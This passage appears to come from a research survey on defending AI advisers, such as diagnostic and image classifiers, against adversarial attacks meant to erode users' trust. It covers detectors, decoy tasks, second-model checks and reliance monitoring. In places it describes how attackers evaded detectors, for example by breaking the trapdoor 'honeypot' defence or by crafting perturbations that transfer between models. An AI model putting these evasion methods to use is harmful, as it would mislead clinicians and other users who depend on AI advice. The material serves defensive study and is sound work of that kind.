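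This check catches even the faintest perturbation, but ordinary processing also changes files. For example, in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) shrank mammograms from up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels to 1,728 by 1,408 before giving them to a model. An owner has to check the file before such a step, or repeat the step on the original and compare the results. Neither method detects changes an intruder makes after the last check.

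The check also can't detect a change to the object itself. If someone puts tape on a speed-limit sign, the camera accurately records the taped sign, and the hashes match. The check doesn't help when the attacker supplies the input, as when a loan applicant uploads a document, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. And because it covers only the input, it can't detect someone rewriting the recommendation on its way to the screen.

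The signature should accompany the image as separate data, because a watermark hidden in the pixels changes the model's input. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* treats such watermarks as a form of attack.

### Whether people can see the changes

People can't be expected to see most perturbations. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues attacked models that classify kidney and stomach cancers from microscope slides. At a strength of 0.0015, the attacks made a standard network (a ResNet, like the bird adviser) do worse than guessing on kidney cancer. In a blinded test, the noise became visible only at a strength of about 0.19, more than 100 times higher.

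Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images made a diagnostic model misclassify 69% of the cases it had previously got right. Five breast-imaging specialists then took a test using images that were half real and half altered. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side, and took the test again with new images.

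| Experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The training clearly helped only one of the five radiologists, the one with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images but also rejected more real ones, which suggests that she had become more suspicious rather than more perceptive. After the training, the least experienced radiologist did worse than guessing. Nobody explained the pairs to the radiologists, so training that included explanations might help more.

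These images suit a trust-preserving attack, because the model's wrong diagnosis matches what the radiologist sees. A trust-lowering attack needs a diagnosis that conflicts with what she sees. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch an attack by invisible noise, because the model's output doesn't fit a picture that looks unchanged. But the expert sees only the wrong answer and not the tampering, so she is likely to blame the model. Fan and colleagues describe human checking as an extra layer of defence that an attack has to get past, whereas a trust-lowering attack depends on the human noticing the error.

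People detect fake images somewhat better when they have a real one to compare. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged chest X-rays one at a time, some real and some made entirely by general-purpose image generators. They identified 45% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. Detection improved when they saw a synthetic X-ray they had previously missed beside a real one. The study didn't test perturbed images, but these error rates would be a problem there too. At these rates, if one X-ray in 1,000 were fake, only about one in 170 of those flagged would be fake. Wang and colleagues recommend tracking where images come from, which requires signatures rather than visual inspection.

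### How a detector works

Software can look for traces of an attack that people can't see. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed one of the simplest detectors. It assumes that coarsening a picture slightly should disrupt an attacker's careful changes but leave a real sparrow recognisable.

1. Run the model on the picture and record the probability it gives to each label.
2. Make a "squeezed" copy, either by allowing fewer shades of each colour or by blurring neighbouring pixels together.
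3. Run the model on the copy.
4. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, for example by adding up the differences for all the labels.
5. Flag the picture if the total exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets by running clean pictures through the same steps.

Suppose that squeezing a clean photograph of a sparrow moves "sparrow" from 95% to 90%, "gull" from 2% to 5% and everything else from 3% to 5%. The total difference is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10. On an attacked photograph, "gull" might fall from 90% to 20% while "sparrow" rises from 5% to 75%, a total of 1.40. A threshold anywhere between the two separates them. (These figures are invented.)

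Reducing the number of shades works by rounding each pixel value to the nearest remaining shade. If a colour has eight shades instead of 256, the shades are about 36 steps apart, so after a change of 8 steps, nearly four in five pixel values still round to the same shade.

Xu and colleagues combined several ways of squeezing and tested them against eleven types of attack. They detected 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on two collections of photographs, with false alarms on about 5% of clean pictures. But the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector, and Xu and colleagues said they couldn't guarantee success against an attacker who knew about it.

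### Why detectors have such a poor record

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) confirmed that reservation within months, finding that an attacker who knows about the colour reduction can still succeed with small perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the signs they looked for were not inherent to adversarial images. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. Attackers have since defeated many more detectors by adapting to them.

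Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a detector is reliable for all changes up to a size ε. It accepts a clean picture and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Anyone with this detector could, in principle, build a classifier that gives the right label despite changes of up to ε/2:

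1. Give the altered picture to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all the pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

The search must succeed because the clean original lies within ε/2. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly.

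The search would take far too long to build a practical classifier this way, so Tramèr uses the result to test whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible. If a detector handles 90% of pictures correctly at ε = 8/255, a classifier must exist that is right on 90% of them at 4/255. On a standard collection of small photographs, the best classifier at the time was right on about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr reviewed, 12 failed the test because their claimed accuracy implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

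Tramèr argues that even a classifier too slow to run would be enough of a breakthrough to cast doubt on the detector, because a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. The argument doesn't rule out detectors that catch less capable attackers. It concerns the worst change that anyone could make, and an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is unlikely to find that change.

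### Detectors in 2026

Researchers now more often test a detector against attackers who know about it. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, includes such attacks in its final evaluation.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on pictures designed to fool both. The classifier names the bird, and the system rejects that answer if the verifier gives it too low a probability. With false alarms on 5% of clean pictures, the verifier caught 39–47% of attacks by people who knew how it worked and could change each pixel only slightly. Four older kinds of detector caught 0–2.4% in the same test.

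The verifier did much worse against attacks that limited the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. It caught fewer than 3% of these attacks on two of the three image collections, but 62% on the third. Its training had included only attacks that limited the change to each pixel.

Catching 40% of tampered photographs is useful to a defender because an attack on trust takes several tampered answers. If each flag is independent, the verifier would catch at least one of five tampered photographs 92% of the time. However, it would also raise at least one false alarm in 56% of sessions with 16 clean photographs. Requiring three flags before anyone acts would cut false alarms to 4% of these clean sessions, but would also miss half of the attacked sessions. Even a detector with a 2% false alarm rate per photograph, which *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for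 Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) aims for, would flag something in 28% of clean sessions.

Other recent results are harder to apply to a determined attacker. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on projected gradient descent also recognised four other types of attack well. This is encouraging for defending against unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't show that the detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that, on cancer images, detectors were accurate on perturbations above a certain size and less accurate on smaller ones, although the smaller ones also did less damage to the model.

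A stateful detector looks for runs of similar queries instead of examining each picture on its own. Attackers send such runs when they have no access to the model's internals. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports a test in which two attacks of this kind succeeded 35% and 55% of the time against an older detector, Blacklight, and never against the paper's new one. An attacker who adapted to the new detector succeeded only by adding a lot of noise to the picture. Stateful detection might stop the underconfidence attack, which needs many queries per image, but it would not stop the attacker in the bird experiment, who had the model itself and didn't need to query it.

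### Asking a second model

The owner can also run the same picture through a second, differently trained model and compare the answers. This check works much better on easy tasks. Suppose that the two models disagree on 2% of easy photographs and 20% of hard ones when nobody has tampered with them, and that a perturbation fools only the adviser, so the models nearly always disagree on a tampered photograph. A disagreement is then about 50 times as likely under attack as otherwise for an easy photograph, but only five times as likely for a hard one. An attacker who wants to reduce trust would prefer easy tasks, where this check is strongest.

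It is weaker if the same perturbation fools both models. Researchers have known since the first work on adversarial examples that a perturbation made for one network often works on another. If half of them transfer and produce the same wrong label, the 50 falls to 25. If 98% do, a disagreement is no more likely under attack than without one. (A perturbation that makes the second model give a different wrong answer still produces a disagreement, so the owner is safe from partial transfer.)

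How often perturbations transfer seems to depend on how different the two models are. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. At the highest strength they used that was still invisible, projected gradient descent changed the ResNet's answer on 50% of image tiles and the transformer's on 14%, though the transformer was just as accurate on clean slides. The attacks targeted each model directly, so the results are better evidence of which model is harder to fool than of how often perturbations transfer. They still make the transformer a sensible partner for a ResNet adviser. At a much higher strength, 0.1, the gap nearly closed, with answers changed on 64% of tiles for the ResNet and 61% for the transformer.

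In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) retrained networks in an unusual way and found that perturbations made for the ordinary versions produced the attacker's chosen label on the retrained ones no more than 3% of the time. But researchers also design attacks to transfer between models, and *LatAtk* presents one for medical images. An attacker who knows which second model the owner uses can target both models.

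Unlike any detector of adversarial inputs, the second model can also help catch an intruder who left the picture alone and rewrote the recommendation, if the owner compares its answer with what appeared on the user's screen. This check doesn't cover poisoned training data if both models learned from the same data. It also misses attacks that leave the recommendation correct and lower only the confidence score, unless the owner compares the scores as well.

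### Protecting the easy tasks

All these checks cost money and raise false alarms, so the owner must decide where to use them. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* makes two suggestions in one sentence of its ethical statement, but tests neither. If attackers prefer tasks on which people are highly confident, defenders should work hardest to make the model robust on those tasks, or place decoys among them.

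The first suggestion is the more conventional. One way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which adds perturbed pictures with the correct labels to the training data. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried this on kidney slides, the ResNet's score on clean images fell only from 0.960 to 0.954, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the strongest invisible attack, the ResNet scored 0.932 with adversarial training and 0.429 without it. However, they trained the model on the same type of attack they tested, and they say the method requires precise knowledge of the future attack.

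Concentrating the second-model check on easy tasks makes sense because the models rarely disagree there without an attack, so each alarm is stronger evidence of one. But the case for this focus as a defence against attacks on trust depends on the small effect found in the bird experiment. If errors on hard tasks damage trust nearly as much, as they may when users get feedback, the attacker can target those tasks instead and lose little.

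### How a decoy would work

The paper doesn't say what a decoy would look like in practice. A workable version might go as follows:

1. The owner picks photographs that people find easy and whose correct labels are certain.
2. The owner runs them through a protected copy of the adviser and keeps the ones it gets right.
3. The owner slips them in among the real tasks, where nothing distinguishes them.
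4. A program compares the recommendation that comes out at the far end with the one from the protected copy. If they differ, it alerts the people who can search the logs.

The strength of the method is in the last step. When an adviser calls an ordinary photograph a gull, it may simply have made a mistake. When it does so on a decoy, it has given a different answer to a file that it got right before, and for an image classifier with fixed settings that shouldn't happen. A software update or a faulty image converter could still be responsible, so the alarm doesn't prove an attack. It does rule out ordinary misclassification, which is the most common innocent explanation. (A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the owner would have to know how much its answers normally vary.)

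Whether decoys catch an attacker depends on which photographs the owner uses. If the owner had added two easy decoys to the eight easy photographs in Phase 1 of the bird experiment, an attacker choosing five targets at random from the ten would have hit at least one decoy 78% of the time. The actual attacker chose the five photographs with the highest predicted confidence, so he would almost certainly have hit a decoy if the two were exceptionally clear pictures, and almost certainly have missed both if they were difficult ones.

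A patient attacker is harder to catch. If one easy task in 20 is a decoy and he tampers with ten easy tasks over several months, he has a 60% chance of missing every decoy. He still has to consider the risk of exposure, which counts towards the penalty for each attack in the simulations by Lu and colleagues. If exposure would be as bad for him as 12 rejections, at 0.5 each, a one-in-20 chance of exposure adds 0.05 × 12 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the penalty. That alone equals the highest fixed penalty they simulated, and when the fixed penalty was very high, their algorithm did only about as well as never attacking. Decoys could therefore deter an attacker who believes they exist, even if they never catch him.

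### What decoys cost

The most obvious drawback of decoys is that they take up the user's time. If one task in 20 is a decoy, she does about 5% more work than the real tasks require. A program could answer the decoys instead, but then an attacker who watches her decisions might notice tasks that nobody seems to be working on.

A worse problem arises if the attacker tampers with a decoy's answer, because the user then sees a ridiculous answer to an easy question, which is what the attacker wanted. The owner could avoid this by holding back each decoy's answer until the program has checked it, but the check would then miss tampering in the last step before the screen. Telling the user afterwards that the question was a decoy might undo some of the damage or might make her doubt all the other answers, but nobody has tested which.

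Decoys also have to look real to an intruder who may have read everything in the system. This is harder for a mammogram than for a photograph of a bird, because a mammogram belongs to a patient with earlier scans and clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to recognise a substituted image by comparing it with these records, and an intruder with access to them could recognise a decoy in the same way. If the decoy is given a convincing false history, a doctor might act on it.

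An attacker who suspects decoys could also avoid the easiest tasks. If the bird experiment's result holds here, errors on the other tasks would harm trust less, so the owner might accept this.

### Decoys inside the model

The best-tested decoys for adversarial attacks are planted in the model itself, and their record is discouraging. Shan and colleagues train the model so that adding a particular small pattern to any picture produces a particular wrong label. They call this planted shortcut a trapdoor. An attacker looking for a perturbation that gives that label tends to find the trapdoor, because it is easier to reach than the model's natural weaknesses. The perturbed picture then causes nearly the same activity inside the network as the trapdoor pattern does, and the defender flags any input whose activity is too similar.

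With a trapdoor for every label, the defence caught at least 94% of attacks from six methods when the attackers didn't know about the trapdoors. It raised false alarms on 5% of clean inputs and lowered the model's normal accuracy by at most about one percentage point. After a conference accepted the paper, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. Shan and colleagues report in the final version that his two attacks effectively broke the basic design. One of them got past the detector nearly 90% of the time on handwritten digits. Checking a random 5% of the network's neurons, a different set each time, reduced that success rate to about 40%.

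Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detection rate of the basic honeypot defence to 0%. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported evading the defence again, and the defence's inventors confirmed the result.

These failures don't necessarily carry over to decoys placed among the tasks. A trapdoor is part of the model, so an attacker with a copy of the model can study it for as long as he likes. The owner keeps the list of decoy photographs outside the model and can change it every day. An attacker could learn which photographs are decoys only by breaking into another system or by spotting some difference between the decoys and the real tasks. Decoys therefore seem harder to defeat than trapdoors, but trapdoors also looked strong until someone set out to beat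 them, and no one has yet tried to beat decoys of this kind.

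## Noticing a fall in reliance and repairing it

Hashes, detectors and decoys all check the adviser or its inputs. The owner can also monitor the users, because an attack on trust succeeds only if it changes what they do. The warning sign is that users rely on the adviser less even though its audited accuracy (its accuracy on a sample of cases whose answers the owner has checked) has not fallen.

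| | Reliance holds | Reliance falls |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accuracy holds | Normal service | An earlier attack, tampered confidence scores or explanations, or a harmless change in the users or tasks |
| Audited accuracy falls | Errors that users haven't noticed, perhaps from a trust-preserving attack | Users reacting to real errors |

This alarm can catch tampering that doesn't produce wrong answers, such as falsely low confidence scores. It can also expose an intruder who rewrites recommendations on the way to the screen, which an audit of only the model's output would miss. But the alarm comes late, because users are already rejecting good advice by the time reliance falls.

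### How an owner could monitor reliance

The switch fraction is the better measure here, but to calculate it the owner needs users' first answers, which many systems don't collect.

Detecting a fall in reliance also takes a lot of data. Suppose that users normally switch to the adviser's answer in 60% of disagreements and that an attack lowers this to 45% (invented figures). A sequential test with the same threshold as the one for errors would need about 100 disagreements to detect the drop. A user who is right 60% of the time disagrees with an adviser that is right 96% of the time on about 40% of tasks, so detection would take about 250 tasks from one user. Pooling data from fifty users would reduce this to five tasks each, but pooling helps only if the attack affected most of them.

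An owner could get more out of the same records with the hidden Markov model that Lu and colleagues designed for the attacker:

1. Fit the model to decisions from a period with no known attack.
2. Update the estimate of each user's trust after every acceptance or rejection.
3. Predict separately how much she should trust the adviser, given the right and wrong answers she has seen from it.
4. Raise an alarm when the trust estimated from users' decisions stays well below the prediction.

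Without the third step, the alarm would go off whenever an adviser that wasn't under attack made more mistakes than usual. The owner is better placed than the attacker to run this model, because he already has the real users' decisions and doesn't need to attack anyone to get them. Nobody appears to have built such a monitor.

The predictions in the third step would probably be rough. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating people's trust, mostly from the adviser's results so far. The estimates correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. No method scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lower when a method misses moments of low trust or raises false alarms.

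Owners could ask users how much they trust the adviser. This seems to do little harm, since participants who rated their trust after every task switched on 48.6% of disagreements, and participants who never rated it switched on 49.9%. But ratings are more useful for following a group than for singling out a user, because they only weakly predict what one person will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation. Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching, but they first averaged the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between people.

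### Harmless reasons for a fall

A change of staff can lower average reliance even if no one changes their behaviour. Suppose experienced users switch to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements and newcomers in 40%. If newcomers grow from a tenth of the workforce to half, the average falls from 58% to 50%. Newcomers could also raise the average, since most of the students who talked to language models relied on them heavily at first.

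The effect of task difficulty on reliance is just as hard to predict. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link harder tasks with more over-reliance, so reliance might fall on an easier batch of work and look like the result of an attack. But in Cao and Huang's experiment with spatial puzzles (*Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, 2022), people whose AI made occasional small errors agreed with it less on the harder puzzles (83%) than on the easier ones (96%). The owner therefore has to compare reliance on tasks of similar difficulty.

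If the suspected attack was narrow, it is easier to tell whether bad publicity caused the fall in reliance instead. A newspaper story about the adviser's mistakes should affect users everywhere, while an intruder who controls the screens in one hospital ward should affect only that ward. The owner can compare reliance in that ward with reliance in others over the same weeks. This comparison stops working once staff from different wards talk to each other or newspapers report the attack.

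A fall in reliance can be good if users have become better at the task and overrule the adviser when it is wrong. The owner should check whether users are rejecting correct advice before trying to change their minds. Users who reject correct advice need help whether or not anyone attacked them.

### Watching users' eyes

Some researchers have looked for a faster signal in eye movements, which a tracker can record before the user decides. Cao and Huang analysed data from 35 people who worked out how a structure of coloured blocks would look from above or below. An AI suggestion appeared about halfway through each puzzle.

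The paper's abstract describes a strong correlation between the share of time people spent looking at the suggestion and their agreement with it, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Gaze correlated somewhat better with people's own sense of how much they had relied on the AI, at 0.30 to 0.37. People agreed with a perfect AI on 98% of the squares and with one that got half the squares wrong on only 55%, yet the share of time they spent looking at the suggestions did not differ significantly. They did look at the suggestions more in the harder view (17% of the time, against 13%). An alarm based on this measure would therefore have responded to difficult puzzles and missed the fall in agreement.

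More detailed measures may do better. *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance* (Cao, Ke and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that assesses reliance halfway through a task and also works for new users. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people verify an AI's alarms during time-critical monitoring, such as drone operators do. Its model detected both over-reliance and under-reliance while people worked, and a second user study confirmed this. Measuring verification is useful because it distinguishes users who check a recommendation before rejecting it from those who dismiss it unread.

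A gaze monitor trained on honest advice might misread users during an attack, however. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 54 people who judged factual claims with correct advice, incorrect advice or none. The relationship between people's gaze and their reported effort and confidence differed across these conditions. The researchers also report using gaze to predict whether a decision was right with about 79% accuracy, but always guessing "right" would have done as well, because participants were right on about 79% of their decisions.

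### Explanations for distrustful users

*Adjust for Trust* also provides the best evidence that an adviser can reduce under-reliance once it has set in. The study involved no attacker. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI adviser. For each problem, they answered, saw the adviser's answer and confidence score, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

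In one task, people with university degrees answered two-option school science questions. They were right 67% of the time alone, and their adviser was right 71% of the time with accurate confidence scores, or 64% of the time with scores that were too high. In the other task, doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. The doctors were right 74% of the time alone, and their adviser was right 71% of the time. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

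When the doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then made the adviser respond to each person's last rating. If the rating was 4 or lower, the adviser added a supporting explanation, a few sentences arguing for its answer. If it was 9 or 10, the adviser added a counter-explanation, a reason why its answer might be wrong.

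| Change compared with no explanation, across the three settings | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| The error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Over-reliance down 10–23% |
| Under-reliance and over-reliance added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

These figures cover only moments when trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the adviser's. The effect over a whole session was smaller.

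The gain in accuracy is more impressive than it looks, because the advisers were about as accurate as the participants. Following advice more often, regardless of its quality, would have improved accuracy very little. The explanations probably helped participants tell good advice from bad. In a further test with 60 people and a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, under-reliance when trust was low fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance when trust was high fell from 56% to 42%.

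The size of these effects is uncertain for three reasons. First, the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but they compared only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those moments. Second, a few distrustful people could have supplied much of the low-trust data. Third, the supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait before people could decide, and the wait may have produced part of the benefit. A 10-second pause alone did reduce over-reliance among people with high trust.

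Showing a supporting explanation every time lowered the doctors' accuracy, so the adviser has to detect when trust is low. A 10-second message falsely claiming that the AI was thinking did not help distrustful people.

The explanations came from another language model, GPT-4o, which was told to argue convincingly for every option, including the wrong ones. This is the main danger for someone recovering from an attack, because if an attacker were still altering recommendations, a system built this way would defend the altered answers to the very users who had become suspicious of them.

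### Letting the adviser earn back trust

An owner can also wait for correct answers to restore reliance, but this may take a long time, and it works only if users find out that the answers are correct. In *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, Ka and Ukkusuri (2026) simulated drivers in a model of the Sioux Falls road network. For 50 days, an attacker made certain routes look faster than they were. The drivers compared the guidance with their actual journeys and, in judging it, gave each bad day five times the weight of a good one.

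Distrust protected these drivers during a strong attack, when total travel time rose by 2.8%, compared with 31.6% in a version where trust could not change. After the attack, traffic returned to normal 77 days before trust did. Ka and Ukkusuri call this interval a hidden vulnerability window, because drivers still discount sound guidance while the roads appear to have recovered. An owner who monitored only the traffic would declare the incident over too soon.

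The 77-day figure depends on the chosen weights, which the researchers did not fit to real drivers. There is some human evidence in the same direction. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 driving-simulator study in which trust fell sharply after a cyberattack and only partly recovered, even though the car then worked without error.

The owner might speed this up by showing users recent cases in which they overruled the adviser, along with the correct answers. These would have to include cases in which the users were right, or the owner would be promoting the adviser instead of giving feedback.

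### Telling users about the attack

If users learn that someone planted the errors, they have less reason to think the adviser is incompetent, but they also learn that someone can tamper with it. The news should restore reliance only if they believe the tampering has stopped.

No experiment seems to have tested how to repair reliance on an AI adviser after an attack. In the closest work, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed people in Britain and Japan animations of a self-driving car that suffers a cyberattack, then described how the company responded. Their first experiment had 163 usable participants. Trust in the car and the company fell sharply after the attack, but less if the company responded responsibly. A high rating for the company's preparedness raised trust before the attack. Participants only watched the car on a screen, so the results show their attitudes, not whether they would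 rely on it again.

Being open about an attack doesn't necessarily reduce the loss of trust. In the simulated-car experiment by Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, mentioned earlier, trust fell more after an open ransomware attack than after a silent display failure. But Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite research on data breaches in which late disclosure caused a larger immediate loss of trust and left less chance of repairing it.

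Experiments with robots have produced conflicting results about what to say after a failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it least. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other experiments in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than a denial, and a denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing. Saying "We were attacked" both blames an outsider and admits that the outsider got in. Apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. Breaking a promise also reduces trust more than failing again after a simpler repair, so an owner who can't be sure of keeping intruders out would be unwise to promise that there will never be another attack.

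### Hiding users' behaviour from the attacker

The records that let an owner notice distrust would also help an attacker time each act of tampering. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues suggest hiding or randomising these signals and watching for signs of someone probing users' reactions. In their example, a self-driving car checks its map against its cameras at random moments, so that an attacker can't predict when the driver will trust a sign without checking it. They did not test any of these ideas.

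One simple version would randomly reverse a quarter of the decisions in the usage log. In the earlier example of belief updating, one rejection cut the attacker's belief in the user's high trust from 0.8 to 0.4. With the altered log, it would fall only to 0.69. The owner could still estimate the average for a group. If the log shows 60% acceptance, the true figure is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 70%. But the owner would need four to five times as much data to match the precision of an unaltered log, so the owner's alarm would be slower too.

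The official record of loans or diagnoses has to be accurate, so the owner could add noise only to a separate log. An intruder who can read the screen or the official record would still see the real decisions. Hiding users' behaviour also does nothing against an attacker who ignores their reactions and picks easy tasks in advance, as in the bird experiment. Restricting access to the decision records is probably still worth doing, but adding noise to them is harder to justify.

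A log of every acceptance and rejection also affects users, because it shows their employer who defers to the software and who makes mistakes. Users who know this may accept advice to look cooperative, which would ruin the log as a measure of trust. Other forms of monitoring are more intrusive. Lim, Xu and Rajivan, for example, ran a simulator study with 40 drivers to test whether posture, foot movements and use of the controls reflect trust in a car under cyberattack. A system owner who only needs to detect a general fall in reliance can pool many users' decisions and delete the individual records. The adaptive explanations require data on individuals, however, and *Adjust for Trust* recommends telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

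### When repair does harm

A company that can raise its users' trust at will has a reason to do so whether or not its product deserves that trust. Explanations that support an answer make people more willing to accept it, so a vendor could easily use them to talk users out of justified doubts.

Srinivasan and Thomason's results answer part of this objection. Under-reliance fell without an equal rise in over-reliance, and the same system can offer counter-explanations to people who trust it too much. But the system reacts the same way to a trust rating of 4 whether the adviser is right 95% or 50% of the time, and at 50% the low rating may be sensible. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems should compare people's trust with how trustworthy the adviser actually is.

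A vendor whose model has failed may be tempted to blame sabotage, and users can't check the claim. Ordinary faults are far more common than attacks on trust, of which there is no documented case. A vendor who claims sabotage should therefore show evidence, such as logs that an outside investigator has examined. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the adviser works now.

The owner should therefore confirm that the adviser is sound before encouraging anyone to rely on it. For example, the owner could test it on 200 fresh cases and pass it if it makes no more than 12 errors. An adviser with the normal 4% error rate would pass about 94% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate about 3% of the time. The cases should reach users' screens by the normal route and look like ordinary work, because an attacker who recognised a test could choose not to interfere with it.

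How sure the owner needs to be that the adviser is sound depends on the user. Suppose the adviser is either sound or still has half of its answers corrupted. A user who is right 60% of the time gains from returning once the chance that it is sound passes 25%, as calculated earlier. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the figure is 87.5%. Even with a fully repaired adviser, the expert gains only six correct answers in every 100 tasks, while the weaker user gains 36. The owner should not expect both to return to their old level of reliance, particularly if that level was too high.
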